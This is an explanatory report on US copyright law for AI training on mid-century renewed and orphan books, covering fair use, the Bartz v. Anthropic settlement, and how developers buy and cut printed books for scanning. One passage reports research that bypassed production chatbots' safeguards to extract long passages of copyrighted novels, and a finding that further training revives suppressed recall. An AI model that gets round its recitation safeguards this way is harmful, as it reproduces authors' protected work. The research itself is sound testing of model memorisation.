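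A developer that buys a second-hand copy of a renewed book still needs permission or fair use to train on it. If the book is an orphan, meaning its copyright owner can't be identified or found, the developer has nobody to ask for permission. No US court has ruled on training with an orphan book. Living writers, represented by lawyers, brought the suits against Anthropic and Meta.

### The four factors applied to both books

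The first factor has the same result for both books because it depends on what the developer does with them. If training a chatbot on a book is highly transformative, as Alsup and Chhabria held, that is true whether the book is a children's story or a study of river freight.

The second factor, the nature of the copyrighted work, favors a developer that copies the monograph more than one that copies *Charlotte's Web*. White made up nearly everything in his book, while the monograph is largely tonnages, dates and freight rates. Copyright protects the economist's sentences but not those facts. Ross Intelligence won on this factor but still lost on fair use overall.

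The developer copies both books whole, so the third factor separates them only if the trained model can recite one of them.

The main difference is in market harm. The dilution argument doesn't help the economist's heirs, who have sold no copies for about seventy years and earn nothing from second-hand sales. A thousand AI-written histories of river freight would cost them nothing. *Charlotte's Web* has sales to lose, but Chhabria thought famous authors were the least exposed to dilution, and someone looking for *Charlotte's Web* probably won't buy a different children's book instead.

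The dilution argument would probably most help owners who fall somewhere between these two. For example, an estate might still sell a dead author's renewed 1950s westerns as cheap e-books. Many of its customers would be happy with any decent western, and AI systems can supply plenty. The estate would still need evidence that AI-written books had taken its sales, which the authors suing Meta did not have.

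Chhabria's concern for the incentive to write also applies less well to old books. White died in 1985, so sales of his books can no longer encourage him to write. The argument holds only in a weaker form, that living authors may have less incentive to write if they expect their heirs to earn less decades from now.

The statute also covers potential markets, and the economist's heirs might come forward and reissue the monograph. Training would do little harm to a reissue. A chatbot that answers questions about barge traffic might draw away a few readers, but only by giving them facts, which copyright doesn't protect.

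### What courts and Congress have said about out-of-print books

The Senate committee that worked on the 1976 Copyright Act thought a user had more justification for copying a book that was out of print and unavailable through normal channels. The Supreme Court repeated the point in *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), though that case concerned a magazine's scoop from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs. The committee added that courts should also consider whether some organisation will supply copies of out-of-print works at a reasonable cost, which matters for AI training.

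In *Basic Books v. Kinko's Graphics* (1991), Constance Baker Motley, a federal judge in New York, came close to the opposite view. Kinko's, a chain of copy shops, had sold students packets of photocopied chapters, some from out-of-print books. Motley reasoned that copying out-of-print books might hurt their copyright owners more, because permission fees may be the only income those books still earn.

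Kinko's sold the text to people who wanted to read it, so the case is a poor match for a developer that keeps its scans in-house. Google's scanning of library books is a closer match. Most of those books were out of print, but the Second Circuit did not base its 2015 ruling for Google on that. The fact that a book is out of print will probably help a developer mainly as evidence that the owner has no sales to lose.

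Section 108(h) of the Copyright Act lets a library or archive copy a published work for research or preservation during the last 20 years of its copyright, if nobody is exploiting it commercially and no copy is available at a reasonable price. In 2026 this applies to renewed books published in 1950 or earlier, so it could cover the monograph, but it does not cover an AI company. A copyright owner could argue that Congress chose who should benefit from a book's unavailability and left out commercial users. The company could reply that section 108 itself leaves fair use untouched.

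### Orphan works

Jennifer Urban, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in *How Fair Use Can Help Solve the Orphan Works Problem* (2012) that a missing owner should count towards fair use under both the second and the fourth factors. If nobody is selling copies or licences, nobody loses a sale or a fee when the work is copied. She was writing about non-profit libraries that wanted to put orphan works online, so only part of her argument applies to a company with commercial aims. Unlike those libraries, however, a developer does not show its scans to anyone.

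Orphan works are easy to misidentify. In 2011 the University of Michigan published a list of supposed orphans that it planned to open to its students and staff. One was *The Lost Country*, a 1958 novel by J. R. Salamanca. Within days the Authors Guild, a writers' organisation that was suing over the scans, found that he was alive. Michigan suspended the project, and the Second Circuit later declined to rule on the project because the university had no definite plan to revive it.

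A developer has the burden of proving fair use, so it would need to show that it could not have found the economist's heirs. Companies that scan millions of books don't look for heirs one title at a time, so they are likely to learn that a book has an owner only when the owner sues, and by then it is no longer an orphan work. A court could still ask whether anyone was selling a licence when the developer made its copy.

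A renewed book is less likely to be an orphan work than an unrenewed one, because somebody cared enough to file in the 28th year. The monograph's renewal record gives the widow's name, which could help a genealogist trace her heirs, but she filed fifty years ago.

### Whether collective licensing could create a market

One objection is that copyright doesn't lapse through disuse. The owner of a renewed book has the same exclusive rights whether or not it sells, and may choose to leave it out of print. Failing to find one owner also doesn't prove that a licensing market is impossible, since an organisation could license books in bulk, collect the fees and hold money for owners who appear later.

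Licensing for out-of-print and orphan books has been hard to arrange in the United States. Google's 2008 settlement with authors and publishers would have let it sell access to out-of-print books unless the owners objected, and set up a registry to pay them. Judge Denny Chin rejected the deal in 2011, partly because he thought Congress should decide who should be responsible for orphan books. In 2015 the Copyright Office proposed a pilot scheme in which an approved organisation could license books even for owners who had not joined it, but Congress did not adopt it.

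The settlement in Bartz v. Anthropic offers much better evidence about how hard owners are to find. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) reports that an administrator tried to contact the owners of 482,460 books. The administrator sent notices about nearly all of them, and for 99.5% at least one notice did not come back as undeliverable. By 16 April 2026 owners had claimed 440,490 of the books, or 91.3%. The administrator expected its expenses to be about $15 million, or roughly $31 a book.

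So a body that licensed books for AI training could probably reach most owners of recent titles at a tolerable price. But although every book on that list had a modern identifying number and a copyright registration, nobody had claimed 41,970 of them, with about $3,000 available for each. Some of those are probably orphans too, and the share would surely be higher among monographs from the 1940s.

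One obscure book adds very little to a model, so a developer may not be willing to pay even $31 to license it. If finding the owner costs more than the licence is worth, a voluntary market will not form. Under the Copyright Office's test, insurmountable obstacles to licensing favour fair use. The test would then help developers with an obscure monograph, but not with *Charlotte's Web*, whose publisher is easy to contact.

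In *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case*, the Authors Guild objected that a market for training licences already exists and that Alsup had no basis for denying authors its benefits. That may be true of living authors and active publishers, but it is hard to see how it could be true of the economist's heirs unless someone has authority to sell licences on their behalf.

### Which old books a model can recite

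A model that can reproduce a book's text for readers competes with the book itself, which would weaken a developer's position on the third and fourth fair use factors. Experiments so far suggest that most of this risk comes from famous books.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They used 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000, choosing half at random and half by hand. For each book and model they did the following:

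1. They took a passage of 100 tokens, roughly 75 words, and split it in half.
2. They gave the model the first half and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the second.
3. If the probability was at least 0.1%, or one in a thousand, they counted the second half as memorised.
4. They moved ten characters along and repeated this to the end of the book.

The one-in-a-thousand threshold is very hard to reach by luck. Even a model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would get all 50 right only about once in 200 tries. As a check, Cooper and colleagues ran the test on books from 2025, which the models could not have seen. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, nothing came near the threshold.

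Llama 3.1 70B, a model that Meta released in 2024, had memorised only about 0.6% of Books3 passages on average, but the amount varied enormously between books. It had memorised essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*, from 1949, and could write out the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word from the opening few words. But none of the models tested had memorised more than a little of Graham Greene's *The Third Man*, from 1950, and the same was true of most of the 200 books. *The Third Man* is fairly well known, so fame alone evidently isn't enough for a model to memorise a book.

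Chhabria found that Llama could not reproduce the plaintiffs' books to any useful extent. The tests support this for Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, as every model tested had memorised less than 0.4% of it. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, another plaintiff.

Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting books, but Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered long passages from the models behind four of them in the summer of 2025. The 13 books they tested included *The Hobbit* (1937), *1984*, *The Catcher in the Rye* (1951) and *Catch-22* (1961). They extracted more than 94% of *1984* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. The longest nearly exact passage from *The Hobbit* was 8,835 words with Claude and 205 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Google's Gemini 2.5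 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 produced long stretches of some books without any bypass. Most attempts recovered 10% of the book or less. The researchers used different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies.

All four models are old by December 2026 standards, and developers may have improved their safeguards since. But *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which tested models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on 81 books, reports that further training can bring back word-for-word recall in models that refuse to recite long passages when asked.

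These results count against a developer that trains on *Charlotte's Web*, a much-quoted book with many copies online, though they don't show that any particular model has memorised it. They suggest little risk in training on the monograph, because models seem to memorise text that they see many times, and few people have ever quoted the economist. The amount found also depends on how much text the tester puts in the prompt. When Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B much longer opening passages from Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, the memorised share rose from 12.5% to nearly 80%.

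### Why a renewal strengthens the owner's hand

If a fair use defense fails, what the owner can recover depends largely on registration. The Authors Guild explains that the owner of a book first published in the United States cannot sue for infringement until the Copyright Office has registered the work or refused to (section 411 of the Copyright Act). Under section 412, an owner who registered only after the infringement began generally cannot get attorney's fees or statutory damages, which are fixed sums that a court may award without proof of loss.

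A renewal satisfies sections 411 and 412 because section 101 defines "registration," for those sections, as registering a claim in either the original or the renewed term of copyright. The last required renewals date from 1991, decades before companies began training chatbots. Every renewed book from 1931 to 1963 therefore has the registration its owner needs to sue and to seek statutory damages. Owners of books from 1964 to 1977 can't count on having a registration, because their copyrights continued whether or not they filed anything.

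Statutory damages matter most to owners like the economist's heirs, whose actual losses are close to nothing. Under section 504, a court may award $750 to $30,000 for each work, up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, or as little as $200 if the infringer had no reason to know that it was infringing. Someone who scanned a renewed book will seldom qualify for the $200 minimum, because section 401 generally bars a defendant who had a copy with a proper copyright notice from pleading innocence to reduce the award.

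The heirs would still have to prove that they inherited the copyright. A registration in the widow's name doesn't do that for them.

Some books that a developer wrongly treats as being in the public domain carry less risk. If Congress restored the copyright in a British novel that was never registered in the United States, the owner can sue without registering it, because section 411 requires registration before a suit only for US works. But section 412 still rules out statutory damages, so the owner must prove an actual loss.

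### What a mistake about renewal could cost

The New York Public Library counted about 480,000 books registered from 1923 to 1963 whose owners let the copyright lapse. If a developer scanned all of them and its search had missed renewals for 1%, it would have scanned 4,800 renewed books. The table shows the total it would owe under different awards if every owner sued and won.

| Award per work | Where the figure comes from | Total for 4,800 works |
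|---|---|---|
| $750 | Ordinary statutory minimum | $3.6 million |
| $3,000 | Approximate rate in the Bartz settlement | $14.4 million |
| $30,000 | Ordinary statutory maximum | $144 million |
| $150,000 | Maximum for wilful infringement | $720 million |

Damages across most of this range are unlikely. A developer that searched the renewal records carefully and missed a few entries has a good defence against a charge of wilfulness. According to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2025), courts rarely award the maximum, especially when a case involves many works. Alsup described $750 as the most common award in copyright cases.

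The total is also slightly too high for 2026, because only about 401,000 of the unrenewed books date from 1931 or later. With the same 1% error rate, it falls to $3 million at the ordinary minimum and $120 million at the ordinary maximum.

The error rate matters more. At 2.8%, the worst case for EleutherAI's automated matching, the full 480,000 would include 13,440 renewed books, and the minimum award would rise to about $10 million. Checking all 480,000 by hand at HathiTrust's pace of about five minutes each would take some 40,000 hours, or $2 million at $50 an hour. That is less than the minimum award for a 1% error rate, so a cautious developer might consider it worth the money. A less cautious one might skip the check, expecting that few heirs will ever find out.

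If training is fair use, a developer that only trains on the books owes none of these sums. A mistake about a book's copyright status is riskier for a group that publishes its scans as a public-domain dataset, because the group has then given the public complete copies of a protected book. The rulings in favour of Anthropic and Meta do not excuse that.

### Which older books the Bartz settlement covered

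The Bartz settlement is the largest payment yet for copying books for AI. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case from Alsup, gave it final approval on 20 July 2026. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, and to destroy its pirated files. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people have appealed.

The Associated Press (2026) described the settlement money as compensation for using pirated books to train Claude, but Anthropic stated in the settlement that none of its commercially released models was trained on the two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. The settled claims did not include Anthropic's scanning of books it had bought, and the court rejected one author's request to ban training on scanned books as beyond the settlement's scope.

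Alsup laid down the main limits of the class in his *Order on Class Certification* of July 2025. To qualify, a book had to meet four conditions:

1. Anthropic downloaded it from one of the two pirate collections.
2. It has an ISBN, the standard number that identifies an edition of a book, or an ASIN, Amazon's equivalent.
3. Someone registered it with the Copyright Office within five years of first publication.
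4. That registration came before Anthropic's download, or within three months of publication.

These conditions cut the number of works drastically. Of the 7 million or so files that Anthropic downloaded, some 3 million were duplicates, according to the court's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement*. About 2.5 million of the remaining 4 million works were in languages other than English, and most of those had no US registration. That left about 1.5 million works in English, and fewer than a third of that number made the final list. (The list's 482,460 works and the 480,000 unrenewed books are close only by coincidence.)

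None of the conditions excludes a book because of its age. The settlement website's *Search Tips for Works List Lookup* directs people to the scanned records for registrations made before 1978, so the list presumably includes some books registered then. If Anthropic downloaded *Charlotte's Web* and Harper registered it promptly in 1952, the book could qualify, because its modern editions have ISBNs. Books whose authors had died could also qualify, and the Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Q&A* (2025) told heirs and estate administrators how to file.

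The ISBN condition would exclude the monograph. Publishers began using ISBNs around 1970, so a book that went out of print in the 1950s and was never reissued does not have one. Amazon gives its own numbers to some older books that dealers list for sale, so a few might still qualify. But the lawyers built the list largely by extracting ISBNs from the pirated files and comparing them with publishing databases, a method that tends to miss books without ISBNs.

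The five-year condition probably excluded far fewer books, because most publishers of the time registered them soon after publication. Books first registered at renewal fail the condition, as do books with only a renewal registration, even though a renewal alone satisfies sections 411 and 412. Alsup wanted early registrations because courts presume that the facts on those certificates are correct, so he did not have to examine each book separately.

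The ISBN condition alone probably excluded most of the renewed books from 1931 to 1963, whether or not they were in the pirate collections. The court did not break down its totals by year, so this is an inference from how few books of that age have had a modern edition.

Owners whose books are not on the list get no money from the settlement but keep their claims, and Martínez-Olguín rejected requests to add titles for that reason. Some owners outside the class have already sued Anthropic, including the publisher of the *Chicken Soup for the Soul* books, according to Authors Alliance. If a pirate collection included the monograph, the economist's heirs could also sue and ask for statutory damages based on the 1976 renewal. They would have three years to file, which federal courts in California count from when the owner discovered the copying or should have discovered it.

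## How AI developers obtain and scan printed books

The Bartz settlement covered books that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate sites. The company bought its paper books from ordinary sellers, and most of what is publicly known about that operation comes from company documents that a judge unsealed in January 2026. There is less evidence about other companies. Some comes from tracking devices hidden in parcels, and some is only booksellers' guesses about who is ordering their stock.

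### Why developers buy paper

In January 2026 Ingram, a large American book wholesaler, wrote to its client publishers about a "growing trend in the wholesale book market", in which AI companies were buying physical copies to scan and train on. Someone who pays for an e-book, by contrast, usually gets a licence to read it, not a copy they own. E-books typically come with terms that limit copying, sharing and reselling, according to Publishers Weekly's *Ingram Offers to Not Sell Books to AI Companies* (2026). Many also have copy protection, and section 1201 of the copyright statute generally prohibits breaking it.

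Ingram can refuse to sell new books to AI companies, as it offered to do, but under the first-sale doctrine neither Ingram nor the publisher can stop a second-hand dealer from selling used copies to those companies.

Printed books also contain text that developers can't get elsewhere. *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* (Maiberg, 2026) explains that AI companies have already collected most of the open internet, while much of the text in printed books was never online. Books printed before 2022 also contain no AI-generated text, which can make a model worse if developers train on too much of it.

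### Project Panama

Anthropic called its scanning operation Project Panama. An internal planning document described it as an effort to "destructively scan all the books in the world" and added, "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this." Both quotes come from more than 4,000 pages of filings in the Bartz case. The Washington Post reported on the filings, and Price (2026) reprinted part of its article in *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions*. The excerpt gives no reason for the secrecy, but Anthropic may have feared bad publicity or expected sellers to raise their prices.

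Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had helped create Google's book-scanning programme, to run the project. Staff first discussed buying from libraries and from large second-hand shops such as the Strand in New York. One document included a proposal to approach "a new library that is chronically underfunded". It isn't clear whether Anthropic pursued any of these ideas, and the Strand says it never sold the company any books. Anthropic eventually bought millions of books, often in batches of tens of thousands, from sellers including Better World Books and the British company World of Books. Within about a year it had spent tens of millions of dollars buying and cutting them.

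Verfassungsblog's *AI Is Eating the Book World* (2026) recounts how one scanning company described its process in a document quoted by the Post. A hydraulic machine would cut the books, production scanners would copy the pages, and a recycling company would collect "the completed books". Vendors' proposals mentioned converting between 500,000 and two million books in six months, according to SmarterArticles' *Cut Apart for AI Training* (2026). Those figures describe the capacity vendors offered, so they don't show how many books Anthropic scanned. Alsup wrote only that it bought "millions".

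The evidence for Project Panama is strong because it consists of Anthropic's own papers and a judge's findings. In *Thoughts on Bookselling in the Age of AI*, Scott Brown, a bookseller who has studied the filings, quotes a document that explains the cutting: "books will be cut to provide cost effective conversion". Anthropic began the project in early 2024, more than a year before Judge Alsup ruled on whether destroying the paper helped its fair use defence.

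### Amazon's warehouse in Las Vegas

Booksellers had noticed unusual bulk orders for months before anyone could identify a buyer. In July 2026, a bookseller received an order for around 1,000 books through Biblio, an online marketplace that hides buyers' names. The bookseller agreed to put an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, in one of the books for 404 Media, a technology news site. 404 Media tracked the book as it was flown from California to Milwaukee and then taken to a distribution warehouse near Kenosha, Wisconsin, where it stayed for about two weeks. A truck then took it to an Amazon building in Las Vegas called LAS8.

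Part of that building houses an Amazon team called VGT3, whose logo is a dinosaur holding a book. "All we do is scan books," one worker wrote on a forum for Amazon employees. Another worker gave 404 Media an anonymous interview, published as *Inside the Warehouse Where Amazon Scans and Destroys Books for AI Training*, and described the process:

1. Staff unpack the books into plastic bins.
2. Others scan the barcodes to see whether Amazon needs each book and to remove duplicates. The worker had heard that the rejected books go back to the sellers.
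3. An operator slides a book under a guarded blade and presses a button to slice off the spine. The stacks of loose pages then wait on carts, with pieces of cardboard between what are probably different books.
4. Staff feed the pages through one of 20 to 25 scanners, which look like machines for counting cash.
5. They throw the pages into a large cardboard box, mixed up with pages from other books.

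The stock included new books still in their wrapping, library discards, whole pallets of books in Japanese, and stapled papers that the British government had presented to Parliament.

Amazon has not confirmed that any of this is for AI. It told both 404 Media and GeekWire that it "purchases books through commercial channels" to develop and improve its products and services. The worker said that staff were first told the scans were for Kindles, Amazon's e-readers, but did not believe it. AI training is the most likely purpose, since Amazon could not sell most of these scans as e-books without the publishers' permission. That is an inference, but at least two employees have described the cutting itself.

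Another bookseller, a friend of Brown's, tracked a book along a similar route, through Kenosha and Las Vegas to a warehouse in Mexicali, Mexico, that belongs to a large recycled-paper plant. In an excerpt reprinted in The E-Sylum's *Consuming Mass Quantities... of Books* (2026), Brown argues that nobody would buy a book and send it to a paper plant unless they had already cut and scanned it. But an uncut book could also end up there if Amazon pulps the duplicates it rejects instead of returning them.

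### How large the industry is

Brown estimates that companies could easily have destroyed more than 50 million books for AI. His estimate relies heavily on one contractor, ARC Document Solutions, which sells book scanning for AI training and says it processes about two million books a month.

That number is hard to reconcile with another in the same press release. According to ARC Document Solutions' *ARC to Show Ai4 Attendees How Physical Collections Can Become AI-Ready Data* (2026), the company captures about five million images a day, or 150 million in 30 days. If each image shows one page, that would cover only about 500,000 books of 300 pages a month, not two million. ARC also doesn't say how many of the books it cuts apart or how many are for AI developers, and it offers robotic scanning that leaves books intact. The industry total may well be in the tens of millions, but Brown's estimate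 is too uncertain to rely on.

Reports also name several other companies, but with much less evidence against them. *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was 'spam'* (Sataua, 2026), published in Fortune, includes replies from some of them. ISBNdb, which sells data about books, explained its position on its website after 404 Media reported on its sales pitch. Elon Musk posted his position on X, according to *AI's Need for Content Has Put Rare-Book Dealers in a Bind*, a news story reposted by iTiger.

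| Company | What connects it to book scanning | What it has said |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own documents and a court's findings | It buys books in ordinary commercial markets, and none of its programmes buy and destroy rare or antiquarian books |
| Amazon | A tracked book and accounts from its workers | It buys books to improve its products; it does not mention AI |
| SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company | Musk's own post | Musk asked staff to preserve rare books in a library and scan them "the hard way" |
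| ISBNdb | Web pages offering AI labs up to a million printed books | It has never bought, scanned or sold a book, and the pages were "a test of market interest" |
| Zoom Books, a Canadian dealer | European press reports of bulk buying | The purchases are part of its normal recycling and trading |
| 2077AI, based in Singapore | An email asking Dutch dealers to quote for 3,001 titles, with shipping to China | It did not reply to Fortune |

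Musk's post suggests that his engineers had also been cutting books, since he contrasted his request with "just cutting off the spine". The evidence on ISBNdb and Zoom Books doesn't show that either company supplied a book to an AI developer.

### Why developers cut books instead of photographing them

A scanner with an automatic feeder needs loose sheets, so the book's binding has to come off first. To keep a book whole, someone has to rest it in a cradle, photograph each pair of facing pages with an overhead camera, and turn the pages by hand or with a robot.

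The feeder is much faster. ARC's high-speed machines capture about 300 images a minute, or one 300-page book a minute if each image is one page. The sources that compare the methods don't give a rate for cradles, but the Internet Archive's output gives some idea. The Archive uses custom equipment designed to protect books and has digitised more than 25 million since 2006, an average of roughly 1.25 million a year across all its centres. Anthropic's vendors offered to scan up to two million books in six months for a single customer.

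Cutting also gives better images because loose sheets lie flat. The pages of a bound book curve towards the spine, and a shadow falls in the gutter between them, so software has to correct the picture before it can read the text reliably.

SmarterArticles puts the price of scanning at about ten cents a page for cut books and up to £1.50 a page for bound ones. The figures come from unnamed price guides and are probably retail prices. At ten cents a page, scanning two million 300-page books would cost $60 million. Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars buying and scanning millions of books, so it probably paid less than ten cents a page.

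Brown's estimate that Anthropic could have spared the books for "a few extra million" dollars looks too low. If cradle scanning costs just ten cents a page more than cutting, scanning two million books that way would cost an extra $60 million. His stronger point is that the company spends billions on data centres and could have afforded it. Turvey had worked on Google's scanning of tens of millions of library books, which left the originals intact, so Anthropic knew that the slower method could work on a huge scale. Google, however, was borrowing its books from libraries that wanted them back.

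### Whether developers are destroying rare books

The story became a public scandal in July 2026, when 404 Media published *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books*. One bookseller with many rare, foreign-language and low-circulation titles told the site that weekly sales had risen from about 20 books to hundreds. The seller suspected that AI companies were the buyers but had no clear evidence. Social media users turned this into a claim that AI companies were shredding the last surviving copies of old books.

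Andres Guadamuz, a copyright scholar, read the article several times and found no evidence that AI companies were destroying rare books. On his blog, TechnoLlama, he argued that people had ordered some rare books, but nobody knew who the buyers were, where they scanned the books, or whether they cut them up at all. He also noted that the publishing industry already pulps millions of unsold books every year.

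He wrote this about two weeks before 404 Media published the tracking results, which answered part of his objection. One anonymous buyer was Amazon, and its workers do cut the books. His main point still stands, because a unique book is very different from one that is merely hard to find.

The accounts from the trade mostly describe hard-to-find books:

- Brown himself sold four titles to buyers he believes were AI companies, for $439 in all. One was a 1975 checklist of the languages of Irian Jaya, in Indonesia. Another was a first edition of a children's book, and his $150 copy was the cheapest on AbeBooks, a large marketplace.
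- Jessica DuPont, who runs a shop in Troy, New York, received as many as 60 orders a day from buyers with names like "Green Parrot Project". She told Hell Gate's *The AI Book Devourer Is Feasting on New York's Bookstores* that they wanted obscure academic texts and, apart from one signed book of poems, no prized first editions. She made about $38,000 in two months.
- A South African dealer told Brown that the orders had cleared Afrikaans poetry, obscure local histories and cookery books that had sat on the shelves for years or decades.
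- Ken Gloss of the Brattle Book Shop in Boston had unexpected orders for obscure titles but "nothing of antique value", according to Kiowa County Press' *Destructive AI book scanning practices raise concern for rare books*. Susan Benne, who runs the American association of antiquarian booksellers, had seen the online stories but had not heard of anyone buying rare books for AI training.

The strongest hint of something worse comes from the Amazon worker, who thought some of the books looked rare and had heard that the company orders rare books. This is partly hearsay, and a warehouse worker unpacking boxes may not be able to tell whether a book is rare. 404 Media called the book it tracked rare, but the tracking device could show only that the book reached Las Vegas, not what staff did with it there.

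Amazon has very probably destroyed some books that are now difficult to buy. Nobody has named a title whose last copy an AI company destroyed, but this is weak reassurance because the developers don't publish lists of the books they cut up. Anthropic's promise about "rare or antiquarian" books depends on what the company means by rare, and it might not cover a 1975 monograph with a print run of 200.

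Some dealers judge for themselves whether a book is too rare to destroy. According to The Next Web's *An AirTag in a rare book*, Edinburgh bookseller Derek Walker told the BBC that nobody would lose much if a buyer cut up an academic text printed in 100 copies when libraries held 75 of them. He said it would be far more serious to destroy a book like one he had once sold, the only known surviving copy of an 18th-century edition. Others have cancelled orders for books they thought too rare or important to risk. One of Brown's contacts hesitated to sell an uncommon work on Chicana anarchism because a human reader might then never find a copy, though AI models might never learn from it if she kept it.

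Scarcity could also affect competition between developers. Demand Progress Education Fund, an advocacy group, sent the Federal Trade Commission a coalition letter asking it to investigate whether bulk scanning protects established AI companies from new rivals. The coalition argues that the supply of human writing from before AI is finite. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, defends the practice in *AI Companies Are Destroying Books* (2026) as an efficient way to turn paper into text that also helps companies comply with copyright law. The coalition's worry seems misplaced for common books, since a rival can buy another copy for a few dollars. It is more persuasive for a title with only three copies on the market, if the first developer buys them all.

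### Whether buyers work from lists of ISBNs

Booksellers suspect that the buyers are working through the list of ISBNs. Original printings from 1931 to 1963 predate ISBNs, so if the booksellers are right, the buyers would mostly miss the books whose copyright status depends on renewal records.

Several pieces of evidence suggest that AI developers mainly look for books with ISBNs. Amazon's staff check barcodes first, and the email to Dutch dealers came with a spreadsheet of ISBNs. One bookseller told 404 Media, in a passage quoted by FlowingData, that the very large orders never included very rare books without ISBNs. According to Brown, Anthropic's lawyers repeatedly defined a book as a written work with a 10- or 13-digit ISBN. Brown concludes that the company meant to scan most books published since about 1970, not every book ever printed.

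None of this proves that buyers exclude older books. The lawyers' definition may only have limited which books they had to answer questions about. Amazon's library discards arrive in mixed boxes, which could easily contain books from the 1950s, and the worker didn't explain what happens to a book with no barcode. Even many books from the 1970s lack one, because publishers printed ISBNs for years before they printed barcodes. Still, every title dated in the booksellers' accounts is from 1975 or later. Original printings from before 1964 are probably a small part of what developers buy, but no company has released a list of its purchases with publication dates, which would be needed to check this.

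Developers who buy books by ISBN can still get the text of older books, because a reprint from after 1970 normally has its own ISBN. They would find *Charlotte's Web* in a modern paperback but miss a 1948 monograph on barge traffic that was never reprinted. Publishers tend to reprint books that still sell, and the owners of those books also had the best reason to renew their copyrights. Buying by ISBN therefore probably brings in more of the renewed books from this period than the unrenewed ones, the reverse of what a developer trying to avoid copyright claims would want.

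### Datasets of public-domain books

Developers could avoid both the fair use question and cutting books apart by training on public-domain books that libraries have already scanned. The largest documented collection comes from Harvard. In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) retrieved the scans that Google had made of Harvard Library's books since 2006, extracted the text and released the volumes that HathiTrust listed as public domain. The release contains 983,004 of the collection's 1,075,899 volumes (about 91%) and 242 billion tokens.

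The first release was a poor substitute for the books Anthropic bought. Users had to accept a licence that allowed only noncommercial use. The books are in more than 250 languages. They are also old, with about 60% of the whole collection published between 1820 and 1920, so a model trained only on them would know very little about the past hundred years.

EleutherAI's dataset, the Common Pile, used a cutoff of 1929 for many of its books. That cutoff is out of date, and in December 2026 EleutherAI could add every American book published in 1929 and 1930 without checking renewal records.

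Harvard's collection has no such cutoff because it follows HathiTrust's decision on each book. The dataset therefore probably already includes some unrenewed books, but not many, since most of its volumes are old.

The roughly 401,000 unrenewed books from 1931 to 1963 would add some 93 billion tokens, more than a third of what Harvard released, if they are as long as the average Harvard volume (about 231,000 tokens). Nearly all of that text would be modern English. The real figure would be lower, because some of the books are short and others contain other people's copyrighted work.

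Few datasets include books whose copyrights were not renewed, for several reasons. A program can apply a date cutoff using catalogue records, but it has to search for renewals title by title, and automated matching makes mistakes. Anyone who publishes the dataset then distributes every book still under copyright that was included by mistake. There may also be no scan to publish, and EleutherAI did not know how many of the books on its own list anyone had digitised.

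When Harvard released its books in June 2025, Microsoft lawyer Burton Davis called it prudent to start with public-domain data because it was less controversial than work still in copyright, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *AI needs more data. Will library stacks be their next frontier?* (2025). Unrenewed books are as free to use as books from 1900, but proving that a copyright wasn't renewed takes more work. A commercial developer that relies on fair use has little reason to do that work, because it can train on renewed and unrenewed books alike. People who want to share the books have the best reason to check, but they usually have the least money.

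### A plan from the libraries

Research libraries are trying to offer another way to get scanned books. Dan Cohen and Authors Alliance executive director Dave Hansen led a year-long, Mellon Foundation-funded study of how libraries could make their digitised books available for AI. Cohen (2026) introduced its final report in April in *A Framework for Books and AI in the Public Interest*. The planned Public Interest Corpus would serve academic and non-profit researchers, who often can't get this kind of data, and later perhaps students and the wider public.

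Its users would log in to a secure system designed to prevent infringing uses, so the libraries would not have to publish the books. This could suit renewal-era books whose copyright status is unsettled. A library might let researchers run computations on a 1950 novel without giving them a copy, and a mistake about whether its copyright was renewed would do far less damage than in a public dataset.

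The corpus's planners were still working towards building it in April 2026. They designed it mainly for noncommercial work, so it would not replace book purchases by companies such as Anthropic and Amazon. Cohen and Hansen had argued two years earlier that libraries had already worked through many of the copyright problems for non-profit research, but they left open whether fair use also covers commercial AI.

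## Whether a buyer may scan a book, and whether destroying it matters

Companies such as Anthropic and Amazon will probably keep buying printed books, regardless of what libraries build. The first-sale doctrine lets a company that buys a paperback of *The Spare Room* cut it up, but scanning it still requires permission or must qualify as fair use, even if the company never trains a model on the text.

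Judge Alsup's ruling in Bartz v. Anthropic is so far the only US decision on whether an AI developer may scan books it has bought. He held that the scans were fair use and mentioned more than once that Anthropic had destroyed the paper copies. He didn't say that the law requires developers to destroy what they scan, though some readers concluded that it now does. Older cases suggest that a developer with the right purpose can keep the book.

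### How Alsup justified the scans

Anthropic argued that its fair use defence for training should also cover the scans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument. It reasoned that each set of training data Anthropic drew from its library contained only a fraction of the scanned books, so training could not explain why the company kept the rest.

Alsup then found a narrower justification:

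1. *Anthropic could keep the books.* It had bought them "fair and square", so it could hold them in its library for all the ordinary uses of a book.
2. *The scan replaced the paper.* Contractors threw the pages away, so Anthropic had one copy of each book before the scan and one after it.
3. *The scan was more convenient.* It took up less space, and staff could search it. Alsup reasoned that storage and searchability are not part of what an author creates.
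4. *The scan stayed inside the company.* The authors had no evidence that Anthropic had shown, shared or sold one to anybody else.
5. *The change took nothing that the law reserves to authors.* Alsup went through the exclusive rights in turn. One copy had replaced another, Anthropic had neither added nor removed any content, and it had distributed nothing.

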